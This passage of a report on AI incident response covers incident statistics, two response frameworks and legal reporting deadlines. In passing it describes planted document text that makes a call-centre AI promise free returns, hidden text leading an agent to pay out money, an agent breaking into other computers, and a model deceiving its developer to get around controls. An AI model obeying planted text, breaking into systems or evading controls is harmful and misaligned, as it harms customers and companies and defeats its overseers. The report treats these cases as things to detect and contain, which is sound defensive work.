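| Denial or avoidance | 3.3% to 4.4% |

These figures come from newspaper articles, which are more likely to cover a lawsuit than an engineer restoring an earlier version. A company that ignores an incident may also get no coverage, so the last row is probably too low. The articles often mention plans without establishing whether anyone carried them out. Some incidents appear in more than one database, and the researchers did not remove the duplicates.

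The sorting is also imprecise. When two people independently classified 300 entries, they chose identical sets of labels for only 81. The model's labels matched each person's more often than the two people's labels matched each other, but all three sets were based on category names without definitions. In one case, the model recorded a restriction after ChatGPT falsely described a Norwegian man as a murderer, but the restriction mentioned in the article was Apple's suspension of a different product.

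Individual cases show more about how organisations repair failures. The technology site CNET corrected more than half of its AI-written stories and paused the use of AI to write them. Air Canada promised to update its chatbot but did not refund the passenger it had misled until a tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812. In five records of lawyers who submitted invented court cases, no law firm was reported to have restricted its use of AI.

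Popchanovska and colleagues did not measure whether any response worked, so readers cannot use their counts to decide whether a rollback is better than a warning to users.

### Two frameworks for response

The Coalition for Secure AI's framework is the more practical of two recent ones. It adapts the cycle that security teams already use and matches containment to the type of system. If a system has a memory, staff reset the memory and isolate the system's sessions. If it retrieves documents, they quarantine the suspect source, and if it is an agent, they disable its tools. The framework also lists what to log and gives sample procedures for particular attacks. It is less helpful with an outdated document or a careless edit to the instructions, because it mainly covers security.

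The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, rates systems on observability (how well people can follow what the system is doing) and controllability (how precisely they can limit it). An insurer that buys a claims product it can switch off but not inspect can control the system without being able to observe it. The institute warns that this leads to excessive measures, such as stopping everything because nobody can find the faulty part. It recommends containing the smallest possible unit instead.

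One of its three invented scenarios concerns a call centre whose AI tells every customer that returns are free, because an attacker has altered a document it reads. In the bad version, the company that made the model and the company that adapted it both report nothing wrong, and the call centre suspends its use of AI. In the good version, software detects the altered document and switches to a backup copy without interrupting service. The scenario explains the idea well but isn't evidence that such software would work.

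The institute's proposal also includes an AI "incident judge" that would infer the cause of a failure and choose how to contain it. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because good models often failed to find the faulty step in a long run in the tests of failure attribution described earlier. An automatic system could still withdraw a single permission when a clear limit is passed, since a person can easily restore that permission. It should not delete data or retrain a model on the basis of its own diagnosis.

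No published evidence from exercises supports either framework. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary incident, and the Japanese framework relies on invented scenarios. The US cybersecurity agency CISA held two tabletop exercises with government and industry in 2024 while developing a playbook for AI security incidents. The exercises helped shape the playbook but did not show that organisations using it contain failures faster.

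*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 specialists, who nevertheless ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness. They did not include playbooks among their ten most important priorities. An insurer could get a better idea of a playbook's worth by running a drill and timing how long its staff take to withdraw the refund agent's permission to pay.

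### Duties to record and report

Companies may also have to report an incident to the authorities. The deadlines depend on who they are and what happened.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise | The provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident |
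| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, according to the governor's office |
| EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | First notice within 4 hours, and normally within 24 | The 4 hours run from classifying the incident as major, the 24 from becoming aware of it |

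The AI Act's reporting duty covers serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the incident. It can't wait for a complete diagnosis, but it may send an incomplete report first. Deployers of high-risk systems must monitor them, tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months.

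Companies have longer to prepare for these duties than many guides suggest. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Meghnagi and colleagues, writing in August 2026, still describe the European rules as entering their operational phase that year. The high-risk rules probably would not apply to the refund agent anyway, because the Act's high-risk list covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance but not refunds on home insurance.

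California's law has been in force since January 2026. Under it, a "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, as Sidhu and colleagues explain. The term also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone might not qualify. New York has adopted the same definition. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither law requires an insurer that only uses a model to report anything.

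DORA, which has applied since January 2025, matters more to an insurer in the EU. But it covers events that compromise the security of a firm's computer systems, and firms have to report only the major ones. Hidden text that makes an agent pay out money might count, but a model misreading a policy probably would not. The 31 wrong refunds would also fall far below one of the tests for a major incident, a loss of more than €100,000.

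All four deadlines run from when a company learns or decides something, so a company that doesn't look for incidents can delay its deadline. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare break-in internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. If that was when it found out, and a 72-hour rule had applied, a report on 15 August would have been on time. Slow classification can also delay the deadline under DORA, because a firm that takes several days to decide that an incident is major has four hours from that decision to report it.

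The laws partly compensate by separately requiring companies to look for problems. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor those systems after sale. DORA requires financial firms to have ways of detecting unusual activity promptly and to record all incidents that affect their computer systems. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan that covers how they identify critical safety incidents. A company that avoids looking may break one of these rules even if it never misses a reporting deadline. But a regulator would have to prove that the company's monitoring was inadequate, which is much harder than showing that a report was late.
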